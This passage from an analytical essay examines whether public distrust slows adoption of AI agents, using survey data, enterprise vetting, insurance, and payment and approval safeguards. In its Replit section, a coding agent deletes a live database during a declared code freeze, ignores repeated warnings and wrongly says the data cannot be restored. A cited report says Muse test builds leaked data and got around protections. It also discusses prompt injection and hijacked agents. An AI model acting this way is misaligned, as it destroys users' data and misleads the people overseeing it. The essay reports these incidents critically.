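Even so, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. When Operator froze, it generally gave no error message, and many users didn't realise it had failed. Some blamed their computer or their own ignorance. Customers can keep trusting an agent because they don't recognise its failures.

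The study can't show whether distrust makes people give up, because participants had a researcher watching and a task to finish, while someone at home can just stop.

### Ten million people try Muse

Meta's personal agent, Muse, is the largest test so far of whether people will use an agent from a company they distrust. Meta's reputation was poor before the launch. In a September 2025 poll of 1,519 US adults, 20% trusted Facebook to handle their personal data responsibly and 59% did not (Verasight, *Facebook lacks personal-data trust from six-in-ten Americans*). In the Veleonis survey, voters who viewed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, negatively outnumbered those who viewed him positively by 66 percentage points. Hutchinson warned on 11 August 2026 that the company first had to restore its reputation (*Meta’s lack of consumer trust could derail its AI plans*).

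Meta launched Muse four weeks later, on 8 September. The agent can shop and connect to a user's email, calendar and bank. About a month and a half later, Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had used it, roughly a quarter of them daily. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* cites an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that Muse's retention after 14 days was 23%, compared with an average of 16% for rivals including ChatGPT, Grok and Claude. That is a good result for a new app, but more than three-quarters of the people who tried Muse were not counted as retained two weeks later.

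Reports differ on how many people shop with Muse. Marketing Brew says that over 25% of users had done so, with an average purchase above $200, which would mean that about 2.5 million people have bought something through Muse or at least used it to shop. Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* instead reports that more than a quarter of the active users who shop with Muse spend over $200 on average, which would leave the number of shoppers unknown. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* gives shopping as the most common use and $200 as the average purchase, which fits either reading. The average may also be far from a typical purchase, since nine grocery orders of $20 and one holiday for $2,000 average $218.

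Together with these numbers, one survey result seems to show people acting against their own opinions. Gadget Flow's *First impressions* reports that Oppenheimer, an investment bank, found that only 8% of Americans would trust Meta with their passwords, compared with 30% for Google. The column doesn't give the sample or the exact question, though Verasight's poll is consistent with the result.

But 8% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States is more than 20 million people who would trust Meta with their passwords, twice the number who had tried Muse. All of Muse's users could come from this minority. If more people use a product than trust its maker, the difference is the minimum number who must be using it without trust. Fewer people had tried Muse than would trust Meta, so Muse's popularity doesn't prove that anyone who distrusts Meta has used it. Some of them surely have,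 but the totals don't show how many.

Hutchinson's prediction therefore hasn't failed yet. Meta could have found its 10 million Muse customers without persuading any sceptics, but it plans capacity for more than a billion, and it would have to persuade some to reach that many.

### Chatbots, OpenClaw and coding tools

For chatbots, the same subtraction does show that people use what they distrust. In a survey by Australia's privacy regulator, 4% of respondents believed AI companies were worthy of their trust. That share of Australia's adults is fewer than a million people, but 10.5 million Australians use ChatGPT, according to Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it*. So more than nine million must use it without thinking that AI companies deserve their trust. In the diary study by Beacock and colleagues, daily users also kept using chatbots that had let them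 down.

The head of Roy Morgan, the firm that counted the users, said of Google that distrust doesn't make everyone stop using it right away, but gives a brand "lower forgiveness" and makes it more vulnerable to alternatives. If the same is true of agents, a distrusted agent could grow quickly and lose its users just as quickly after an accident, provided that a rival was ready.

Some people do avoid AI chatbots altogether. The Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans had avoided them, with privacy a leading reason, according to National Law Review. Counts of users leave these people out, so it is hard to tell from a product's success how many customers it has lost to distrust.

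OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, spread rapidly in early 2026 even though researchers had published serious security failures in it. This is better evidence than Muse that known danger doesn't always prevent adoption, because the people who install such software are among the most likely to have heard of its flaws. It is weaker evidence about trust, because installation counts don't distinguish hobbyists who connect their main email accounts from those who risk almost nothing by trying it on a spare computer with an empty mailbox. People who can set it up can also limit its access in ways that most of Muse's customers could not.

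The longest record covers software developers, whom Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys every year. Stack Overflow also sells its archive of human answers as a way to make AI more trustworthy, so it has some interest in reporting distrust. Its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33% between 2024 and 2025. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% over the same period, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

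If the same people answered the questions about use and trust in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, at least 46% of developers used AI tools without trusting their accuracy. The survey received 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Stack Overflow cautions that a new neutral option in 2025 shifted some of the answers about trust. That might explain part of the fall in trust, but the neutral option should also have reduced distrust, which rose.

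The results for 2026 look like a spectacular recovery. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, says that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures don't measure the same thing. The new question asked how much respondents trusted AI's output in their work, and offered these answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
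|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no use of AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose an answer beginning with "I trust it". But a developer who trusts output only when she can easily verify it shows rather little trust, and might have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy. About 23% trust AI for many tasks, and 6.6% include important decisions among them. Trust among developers may have risen in 2026, but these answers don't show whether it has.

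Use kept growing in the meantime. The share of developers using agents nearly doubled, from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily, according to @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地*. These percentages depend on who answers the surveys. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and hear about the survey mainly through the site, and that the question about use changed in 2026.

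Developers seem to use AI less where a mistake could do more harm. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of respondents who developed with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Code in a familiar area is easy to check, while a mistake in a live system reaches customers at once.

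This looks inconsistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that the type of activity explained very little of how much autonomy developers gave their agents. Both results could be true if developers consider risk when deciding whether to use an agent for a job, but rely on habit once it is running. A simpler explanation for the 20% is that many programmers don't look after live systems at all.

### Why use and stated distrust can grow together

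Trying an agent takes little effort and carries little risk. Someone can install Muse, ask it to compare three vacuum cleaners and delete it, and Meta will have gained a user who never delegated anything that could hurt her. The retention figures suggest that many people did something like this. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports Zuckerberg's statement that daily use was more than twice what Threads, Meta's text-based social network, had at its start. Daily use is a fair measure of whether people enjoy the product but a poor guide to how much authority they give it, because a daily user may only ask questions.

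Those who stay may still connect few of their accounts. Gadget Flow's columnist, who distrusts Meta, suggests that Americans who already live on Instagram and WhatsApp could try Muse on boring errands and "leave the bank disconnected". A user who follows this advice acts consistently with her distrust, because she keeps the agent away from her money. In terms of the shopkeeper's sum, she has reduced the possible loss enough that the agent is worth using even if she assumes a high error rate.

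One piece of evidence counts against this explanation. Muse reaches bank accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. According to Cadena 3, Zuckerberg said Plaid had told Meta that it had never seen similar activity on its connector from any other service. He took these connections as a sign that users trusted Muse's security. If he is right, many people are doing what only a small minority of survey respondents said they would accept. But he gave investors no count, and even a small share of 10 million people could make many connections. If 5% of them each connected one bank account, that would be half a million connections. A connected account also doesn't show that Muse moves money without asking first, and users may connect one because the product prompts them to, without thinking about security.

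Early adopters also differ from everyone else. In the PYMNTS surveys, 41% of the heaviest AI users wanted AI to take a hands-on role with their money, compared with 16% of all respondents. Cloaked, a company that sells privacy protection, found a similar gap among 1,009 US adults. Only 18% trusted AI companies to keep their personal data secure, according to ContentGrip's *Meta AI is the most trusted AI platform for personal data*. Among people who used Meta's chatbot, 36% trusted AI to do so, the highest figure for any tool in Cloaked's *How Americans Feel About Sharing Their Data With AI*. Cloaked compared the users of different tools, so the result doesn't show that the public trusts Meta AI most, and ContentGrip's title is slightly wrong. Trusting people may choose Meta AI, or using it may make people more trusting, but one survey can't establish which.

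Cloaked's figures also suggest that convenience can outweigh worry. PPC Land reports that 67% of Meta AI's users were comfortable with AI handling their personal data. If only 36% trusted AI to keep it secure, at least 31% were comfortable without that trust. They may think a leak would do them little harm, or that companies already have their data. Cloaked describes a public that has "run out of better options". Resignation could plausibly explain why people stay on a social network that all their friends use, but it is less likely to explain why they would adopt a personal agent, which they did without until recently.

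At work, pressure can have the same effect. A senior software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) finds coding with AI less fulfilling and has no manager pushing him to do it, but says, "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind." His use of AI is little evidence of whether he trusts it, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the developer surveys to consumers.

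Finally, some people may expect someone else to cover the loss if an agent makes a fraudulent transaction, so they can sensibly let it shop without trusting it. In SEON's survey, 885 respondents had an opinion on who should be responsible for such a transaction. Of these, 65% named the company behind the agent and 14% named themselves. But more than half of the full sample gave no opinion, so most users probably have not thought this through.

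The current evidence suggests that stated distrust doesn't stop people from using AI whose output they can check or ignore, but probably does limit how much money and how many accounts they let an agent control. If so, Altman's point about the bank account holds, but his claim that nobody will use an agent they don't trust is weaker. Muse could still change this conclusion, because spending $200 through an agent is more than a trial.

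Muse's current headline figures, 10 million users with a quarter of them active daily, don't show how many users have connected a bank account. That share would be the most useful number to have, with separate counts for users who let Muse only read the account and those who let it make payments. If 2% had connected one, Muse would mostly be a popular assistant for errands, and the surveys would have predicted its users' behaviour quite well. If 40% had, many more people would have granted access than the surveys suggest, at least among those drawn to the product.

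Even 40% wouldn't show whether these people had acted against their own opinions or had never shared the public's distrust. Meta could find out by asking new users Oppenheimer's question about passwords when they sign up, then checking later what they had connected. If most of them would trust Meta with their passwords, the customers come from the trusting minority. If only about 8% would, and many of the others connect a bank anyway, people are choosing convenience despite their worries. Meta could also track the share of new customers who connect a bank as Muse spreads beyond enthusiasts. That share should fall if early adopters were unusual, and hold steady if they were not.

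An experiment could measure whether worry limits use. Meta could randomly divide users into three groups, offering one a full refund for any mistaken purchase, offering another a useful new shopping feature, and changing nothing for the third. If the refund led many more people to connect their accounts and the feature did not, fear of loss was the main obstacle. If only the feature helped, people had been staying away because the agent wasn't useful enough. A widely reported theft through an agent would provide a rougher test. Users who had merely put up with the risk might disconnect their banks but keep using Muse for errands, in which case the number of daily users would barely change.

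## What do companies require before they let an agent act?

In a company, the person who wants an agent usually needs other people's consent, whereas a Muse user decides alone whether to connect her bank account and risks mostly her own money. A security team checks what the agent could access, lawyers read the supplier's contract, and auditors may later ask why the agent paid a particular invoice. The company also has legal duties to its customers, who can sue if the agent leaks their records.

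Companies should be better than consumers at telling safe agents from unsafe ones, because they can test them and demand documents. But they split the decision between people with different incentives. A sales manager gains if the agent works, while a security officer takes the blame if it fails, so the officer may refuse an agent whose benefits to the company outweigh its risks.

Vetting also costs a company a lot before the agent does its first task. Suppose a review costs $100,000 and each run is worth a net $6, as with the shopkeeper's unchecked agent (both numbers are invented). After the first year, a company with 200,000 runs a year is $1.1 million better off, while one with 5,000 is $70,000 worse off, although the agent is equally safe at both companies.

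### From a trial to live use

The steps vary, but a wholesaler that wants an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds would probably test it on invented records first, where a mistake only wastes time. Most of the safety questions come up when the company wants to connect the agent to real customers. Deloitte, a consultancy, surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders in late 2025. They described integration work, security reviews and compliance checks as central to moving from experiments to live use, according to Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026). Only a quarter of their organisations had moved a significant share of their AI experiments into live use.

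The security review begins with access rights. The refund agent needs one customer's order, but its login may give it access to everyone's. Ali Sarrafi, chief executive of the technology company Kovant, described to Help Net Security an agent that has permission to query all travellers' preferences but should see only one person's when it books a trip. He wants permissions that change with the task, and controls outside the agent that can interrupt it. *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds* (Martin, 2026) reports that 67% of organisations in a survey of 850 executives struggled with data security and access controls for AI. Denodo, which ran the survey, sells data management software.

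Lawyers then ask how long the AI supplier keeps the text it receives, whether it trains models on that text, and who else handles it. Good contract terms reduce the risk of a leak at the supplier, but they don't stop the agent from refunding the wrong person. The credentials buyers most often request are a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines the supplier's security controls, and certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A supplier could have both and still sell an agent that ignores instructions.

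A company has to test an agent to find out how the agent itself behaves, but passing the tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of 140 of its readers and panel members. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that in the past year an agent or another AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that reached customers. A company with fifty agents counts towards that 61% even if only one of them failed, so the figure isn't the share of agents that fail.

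The last permission is to act without a person's approval. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, and 24% were working towards this. The two groups together made up 56%, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

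The fall in trust may mean that companies became more cautious, and some of it could reflect who answered, because the two surveys reached different, self-selected people. The share using OpenAI's own testing tools also rose from 31% to 59% in that one month. Adoption is unlikely to have grown that quickly, so the August respondents probably worked at rather different companies. Plumb notes that trust also fell among final purchasing decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, but they too were different people in each month.

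Once the agent is live, the company has to log every autonomous action and be able to defend it to an auditor. Forrester, a research firm, calls the cost of this a "trust tax" and considers it too high at present, according to ITPro's *'Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it'*. Logs don't prevent a wrong refund, but they let the wholesaler find it, reverse it and show who or what approved it.

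### Insurance

Insurers have become warier of covering agent mistakes that a company's tests missed. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader one for claims arising from any use of AI. Where an exclusion applies, the wholesaler pays for the agent's mistakes itself. This increases the possible loss in the shopkeeper's sum, the opposite effect of the bank's refund, even though the agent hasn't changed.

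Start-ups now offer certification and insurance together. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company publishes a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for those that meet it. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the standard includes tests of the agent itself. The company has an interest in certifying many agents, but the insurer loses money if the tests are too easy, so it has a reason to examine them closely. Armilla, another start-up, developed insurance sold through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. Such a policy would help if the wholesaler's agent got worse, but perhaps not if it had always made the same mistakes.

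Insurers normally set prices from long records of past losses. Almost no such records exist for agents, so a low premium is not yet good evidence that an agent is safe.

### When Replit's agent deleted a live database

Replit sells an agent that lets people who can't program create and publish apps by describing them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing the agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

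According to SaaStr's own account, this was possible because the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which gave the agent direct access to live data during development. Lemkin's team had never imagined that the two versions would share a database. When the agent's queries returned no results, it ran destructive commands. It had also kept changing code after eleven explicit warnings in capital letters.

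The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. He might have lost more if he had believed the agent. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described how to roll back a project. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking", but this is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true.

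Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and, NDTV reports, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit's engineers separated test and live databases within 48 hours, according to Blasting News' *Replit, Masad e il pivot da un miliardo* (2026), though the feature was still in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it. In July 2025, Replit also announced an improved rollback system and a planned mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any (Plushcap, *July 2025 Summaries*, 2025).

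Replit says in its current documentation that the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. Since December 2025, test databases have also run on separate infrastructure from live ones, according to Replit's notes on live databases.

The most important of these changes didn't require a better model. Lemkin's warnings in capitals could work only if the agent followed them, whereas a read-only copy protects the original even if the agent ignores every instruction. A security team would probably have found the shared database in its first review, but Lemkin, like many of Replit's customers, didn't have one.

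The deletion did no visible damage to Replit's sales. In *Replit at $106M ARR*, written for the private-company research firm Sacra, Asplund estimates that revenue had been growing by about 34.9% a month over three months before the deletion. Asplund's *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* puts annual recurring revenue at $106 million in July 2025 and $253 million in October. If those estimates are three months apart, revenue grew by about 34% a month after the deletion, nearly the same rate as before.

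That match is partly luck. If the estimates are four months apart, growth slowed to about 24% a month. Replit itself reported $150 million of annualised revenue in September, according to ABC Money's *Series D Funding Rockets Replit To $9B In Six Months* (2026). That would mean either that growth was slow until then and extraordinarily fast in October, or that Replit and Sacra measured different things. Still, all of these figures indicate fast growth. Investors valued Replit at $9 billion in March 2026, three times its September valuation.

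Customers were buying a product that Replit had changed within days, and sales might have suffered if it hadn't, so this doesn't show that customers are indifferent to safety. SaaStr gave Replit "kudos (mostly)" for a new release that addressed many of the problems, but questioned whether building apps this way without a developer was ready for paid products that hold customer data. Masad evidently thought the danger to sales was serious enough to have people work through the weekend. The case supports a modest version of the market claim, that a company can keep its customers after an accident if it fixes the cause quickly. It provides no evidence that Replit would have earned more by separating the databases before anyone lost data.

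### How far adoption has gone, and what holds it back

Large companies are adopting agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June 2026 by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. Among respondents from companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. A high fixed cost of vetting agents could explain the gap, but large companies also have bigger budgets and more tasks to automate.

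Companies can scale their use of agents and still require a person to approve decisions. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which sells IT services, surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports that only 10% of their organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's approval. Companies, like consumers, are more willing to use agents than to let them make the final decision.

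In the surveys that allow a comparison, respondents don't put security well ahead of money and technical trouble when they say what holds them back, which suggests that distrust isn't the main obstacle. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Readiness Gap* covers executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* reports a survey of 1,050 IT decision-makers by Deloitte and Salesforce, which sells agents.

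| Obstacle | Share naming it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | 63% | PYMNTS |
| Budget | 49% | PYMNTS |
| Governance processes | 48% | PYMNTS |
| Unclear ownership of processes | 46% | PYMNTS |
| Still working out the risks | 42% | Techzine |
| Too little AI expertise | 41% | Techzine |
| Outdated IT infrastructure | 40% | Techzine |
| Connecting applications and data | 35% | Techzine |

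PYMNTS asked about AI in general, so its figures may not hold for agents. When respondents had to pick their biggest obstacle, they split almost evenly across six categories. Only 11% said the technology's functionality and accuracy held them back more than their own organisation did. This counts against the idea that most large companies are waiting for a more trustworthy model, although some respondents who complained about governance may have meant that they had no safe way to supervise a model.

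Poor returns matter too. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, and about 20% said operating costs had limited their use of AI. Forrester also says uncertain returns keep companies in pilot projects. But its trust tax shows why cost and trust are hard to separate. If logging and auditing make an agent too expensive, an executive might tick "budget" on a survey, although the company would need less auditing if it had more reason to trust the agent.

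Writers sometimes attribute adoption figures to trust when the data don't establish the cause. *The Six Challenges of Agentic AI and How to Overcome Them* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites Benchmarkit research in which 85% of enterprises were working on uses for agents but only 5% had one in live use with a meaningful return. The VentureBeat article it links to for the 85% figure describes the 5% as the companies that trust agents enough to ship them. A company could trust an agent enough to ship it and still not get a meaningful return, so the two descriptions of the 5% are not equivalent.

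In the TCS survey, companies choosing an AI product gave more weight to security, risk management and corporate governance than to cost or speed of deployment. Security did not rank first in the other surveys, but the findings are compatible because choosing a supplier is a different decision from choosing whether to use agents at all. A company may insist on a secure product and still be held up by its own messy data.

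In McKinsey's survey, the 6% of respondents who credited AI with a significant benefit and at least 5% of operating profit were much more likely than others to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether controls allowed them to expand or whether they added controls because they had more agents.

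### Does a reputation for safety sell?

Anthropic is the usual example of a company that sells safety to businesses, and Daniela Amodei has said that its guardrails drove demand. In its funding announcements, Anthropic reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $1 billion at the start of 2025, over $5 billion in August 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. In April 2026 it said the figure had passed $30 billion.

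A company can grow this fast for other reasons, though low prices are the least likely here. In August 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens (fragments of text) read by its top model, Claude Opus 4.1, while OpenAI charged $1.25 for GPT-5. Distribution may have helped more, because businesses can buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which many businesses had already vetted.

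The strongest rival explanation is that businesses choose Claude because it writes good code. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic had 32% of businesses' language model use overall and 42% of their use for coding, so its share outside coding must have been below 32%. If businesses chose Claude mainly for safety, one would expect Anthropic's share to be at least as high in customer service or finance, where mistakes can hurt a company's own customers. But coding agents also get broad access to a company's systems, as Lemkin's did, so some buyers may have valued safety there too. Menlo also found that performance mattered more than price when businesses chose models.

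Menlo's result and the TCS ranking could both be true if companies treat safety as a minimum requirement, rejecting any product that fails their security review and then buying the most useful of the rest. Anthropic would then need to be safe enough to pass, but would gain little from being much safer. Records of lost sales could test this. If Anthropic often beat a rival that had passed the security review and scored higher on the buyer's coding tests, its reputation for safety would have real commercial value. Neither Anthropic nor its customers publish such records.

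### The dispute with the Department of Defense

One customer, the US Department of Defense, wanted fewer limits. It had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and in early 2026 it insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can also deter the department's contractors from using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

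Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. Even if the department had spent the contract's full value in one year, that would have been only about 1.4% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue that February. But Anthropic's executives told the court that customers had raised doubts about continuing to work with the company, and that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

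The refusal seems to have attracted other people. Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, although free downloads are worth little next to business contracts. Anthropic's run-rate revenue also more than doubled between February and April, so the dispute clearly didn't stop its growth. But new models and demand for coding agents were also pushing revenue up, so the totals can't show whether Anthropic gained or lost business customers by refusing.

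The limits in dispute also differ from the guardrails Daniela Amodei said businesses were asking for. A bank that buys Claude wants protection from leaks and wrong payments, which would harm the bank itself. Anthropic's two limits mainly protect people the department might watch or attack, and the department saw those limits as a defect in the product.

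## Can refunds, spending limits and approvals stand in for a safer agent?

A company can reduce what an agent's mistakes cost the user without making the mistakes rarer, as the shopkeeper's bank did when it refunded all but $50 of a loss. Altman's comparison with early online card payments at TED suggests that this might be enough to win people over. In The Singju Post's transcript, he recalls that his parents had convinced him someone would read his card number if he put it on the internet, and that shoppers had to fill in a form and then phone the shop. He says people got comfortable after companies built anti-fraud systems.

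### How people came to type card numbers into websites

Encryption dealt with the danger his parents had in mind. Netscape built it into its web browser in the mid-1990s, so anyone who intercepted an order saw only scrambled text. Banks also improved the software that looks for purchases unusual for the cardholder.

Altman didn't mention the rules about who pays for card fraud, which in the United States are older than the web. In 1970, Congress capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. Regulators read the law as imposing no liability when a thief used only the card number. Around 2000, Visa and Mastercard promised US cardholders that they would normally pay nothing for unauthorised purchases on credit cards and many debit cards.

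Americans who were afraid to use a credit card online in the late 1990s had almost no money at stake, because the law already capped their losses. The cap and the encryption already in their browsers can't have been enough to reassure them, and many had probably heard of neither. The card networks' promise of zero liability was simpler and better advertised, but by then millions of people had also shopped online without trouble, so it is hard to say how much each did to reduce the fear. The technology and the rules also depended on each other, because banks could hardly have afforded that promise if fraud had been rampant.

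Rules about who pays can also make the technology safer. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund customers unless they could prove them wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. By Anderson's account, American banks spent less on security and still suffered less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. Refunds are therefore more likely to lead to a safer product if whoever pays them can also prevent the mistakes.

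Card rules and fraud detection were designed to protect customers from strangers who use their cards without permission, but an agent has permission. If it orders the wrong coffee machine, the order comes from the customer's own account and charges her card, so a fraud system is unlikely to flag it. An agent that can read her email can also cause her losses that aren't financial.

### How Muse and Dots limit losses

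Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent might be under attack. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" but that Meta expects its safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging. Each user's agent runs in an isolated part of a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud, where it handles unvetted web pages and messages. Meta stores passwords outside that part, and the agent can use them without seeing them, so an attacker who tricks the agent into revealing everything it knows still doesn't get the passwords.

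A second system, Sentinel, checks whatever the agent tries to send out. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can suggest an action, which Sentinel then allows, blocks or passes to the user to decide. Users can give Muse read-only access to a service, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time.

Muse pays through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a new card number for each purchase, so a thief who steals the number from a shop can't use it again. The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout* reports that Link also covers lost or damaged goods and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. Of these protections, only the return guarantee helps if Muse buys the wrong thing from an honest shop. Sentinel may not detect the mistake, since an order for the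 wrong coffee machine looks much like an order for the right one.

Sentinel or its predecessors have also missed more serious problems. *Meta Muse* (etailment, 2026) cites a Reuters report that test versions uploaded confidential information without permission, and that in at least one case Muse got around its protections and exposed personal iCloud photos. Meta may have fixed these faults before the launch. It now pays outsiders up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. That is stronger evidence of effort than a promise, but the number of rewards Meta has paid would be a better measure of how well the defences work.

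OpenAI launched its own personal agents, Dots, on 29 September 2026 with similar protections. Each dot has its own cloud computer and signs in to websites with saved passwords that the model can't see, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. A dot without a task does research in the background with read-only access, so it can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* adds that a dot needs the user's explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data. These two restrictions are useful because they apply to actions that a refund couldn't undo.

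Hiding a password gives only limited protection. Since 2 December, a dot has been able to sign in with a saved password once the user approves, and it stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies (Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026)). An attacker who hijacks the dot during that time doesn't need the password. Xcelcor also reports OpenAI's statement that its defences against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

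Users can also give a dot their own rules. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests telling it that a budget is a spending limit and not permission to buy. This is sensible, but if only the model enforces the rule, the model can ignore it, as Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's warnings. A check outside the model, such as a fingerprint scan before each payment, can stop a purchase even when the model has ignored the rule.

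### Spending limits and signed permission

Card networks and technology companies have started to build such checks into payment itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", digital records that the user signs cryptographically. If the user is present, she signs for the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs conditions in advance, such as one concert ticket for less than $200. A bank or shop can check whether the purchase met the conditions.

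Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes in 2025. Both replace the card number with a token that an agent can use, and Visa's also lets the user set spending limits that the network can enforce. The companies also have a commercial motive. Yang reports in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe's early lead in agent payments has worried the card companies.

OpenAI worked with both networks and American Express on ChatGPT Wallet, which it began offering to some US subscribers on 13 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with her face or fingerprint. The network issues a substitute card number only after she approves. But Tom's Guide notes that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards already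 saved on shops' websites, so not every purchase has to go through Wallet.

If a user signed an approval for a ticket under $200 and the agent paid $300, the signed record would prove that the agent had exceeded its authority. The record is less useful if the agent pays $190 for the wrong concert, or if a fake shop tricks it into paying $190 for nothing, because both purchases meet the conditions the user signed. A limit on each purchase also doesn't reduce how often the agent errs, so an agent with a $50 limit that makes one bad purchase a day can still cost its user $1,500 in a month.

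### Approvals that people stop reading

Final approval was the safeguard that Signicat's respondents most often said would make them more comfortable. Approval only protects users if they read what they approve. According to Techlicious, Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests, and it warned of "approval fatigue". Meta's executives told Axios they had the same concern, which is why Muse asks only about more sensitive actions.

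The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless. If 93% of the requests were reasonable, a perfectly careful user would have approved 93% of them. A developer could test whether users are paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmless request that any attentive user should refuse, and counting how many people approve it.

Still, users have an understandable reason to stop paying attention to approval requests. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 500 would do harm (both numbers are invented). At five seconds per request, a user would have to read for about 42 minutes, spread over ten days, to catch one harmful request. Most people would probably decide long before then that reading the requests was a waste of time.

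Isolating an agent can reduce the number of permission requests. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a restricted workspace for Claude Code, in which the agent can change files in one folder and reach approved websites without asking, but needs permission to go beyond those limits. Anthropic said this had cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. In the invented example, the user would see eight requests a day instead of 50. If the harmful request were still among them, she would catch it after reading for less than seven minutes. The agent could still damage files inside the folder without asking, but a backup would limit that loss.

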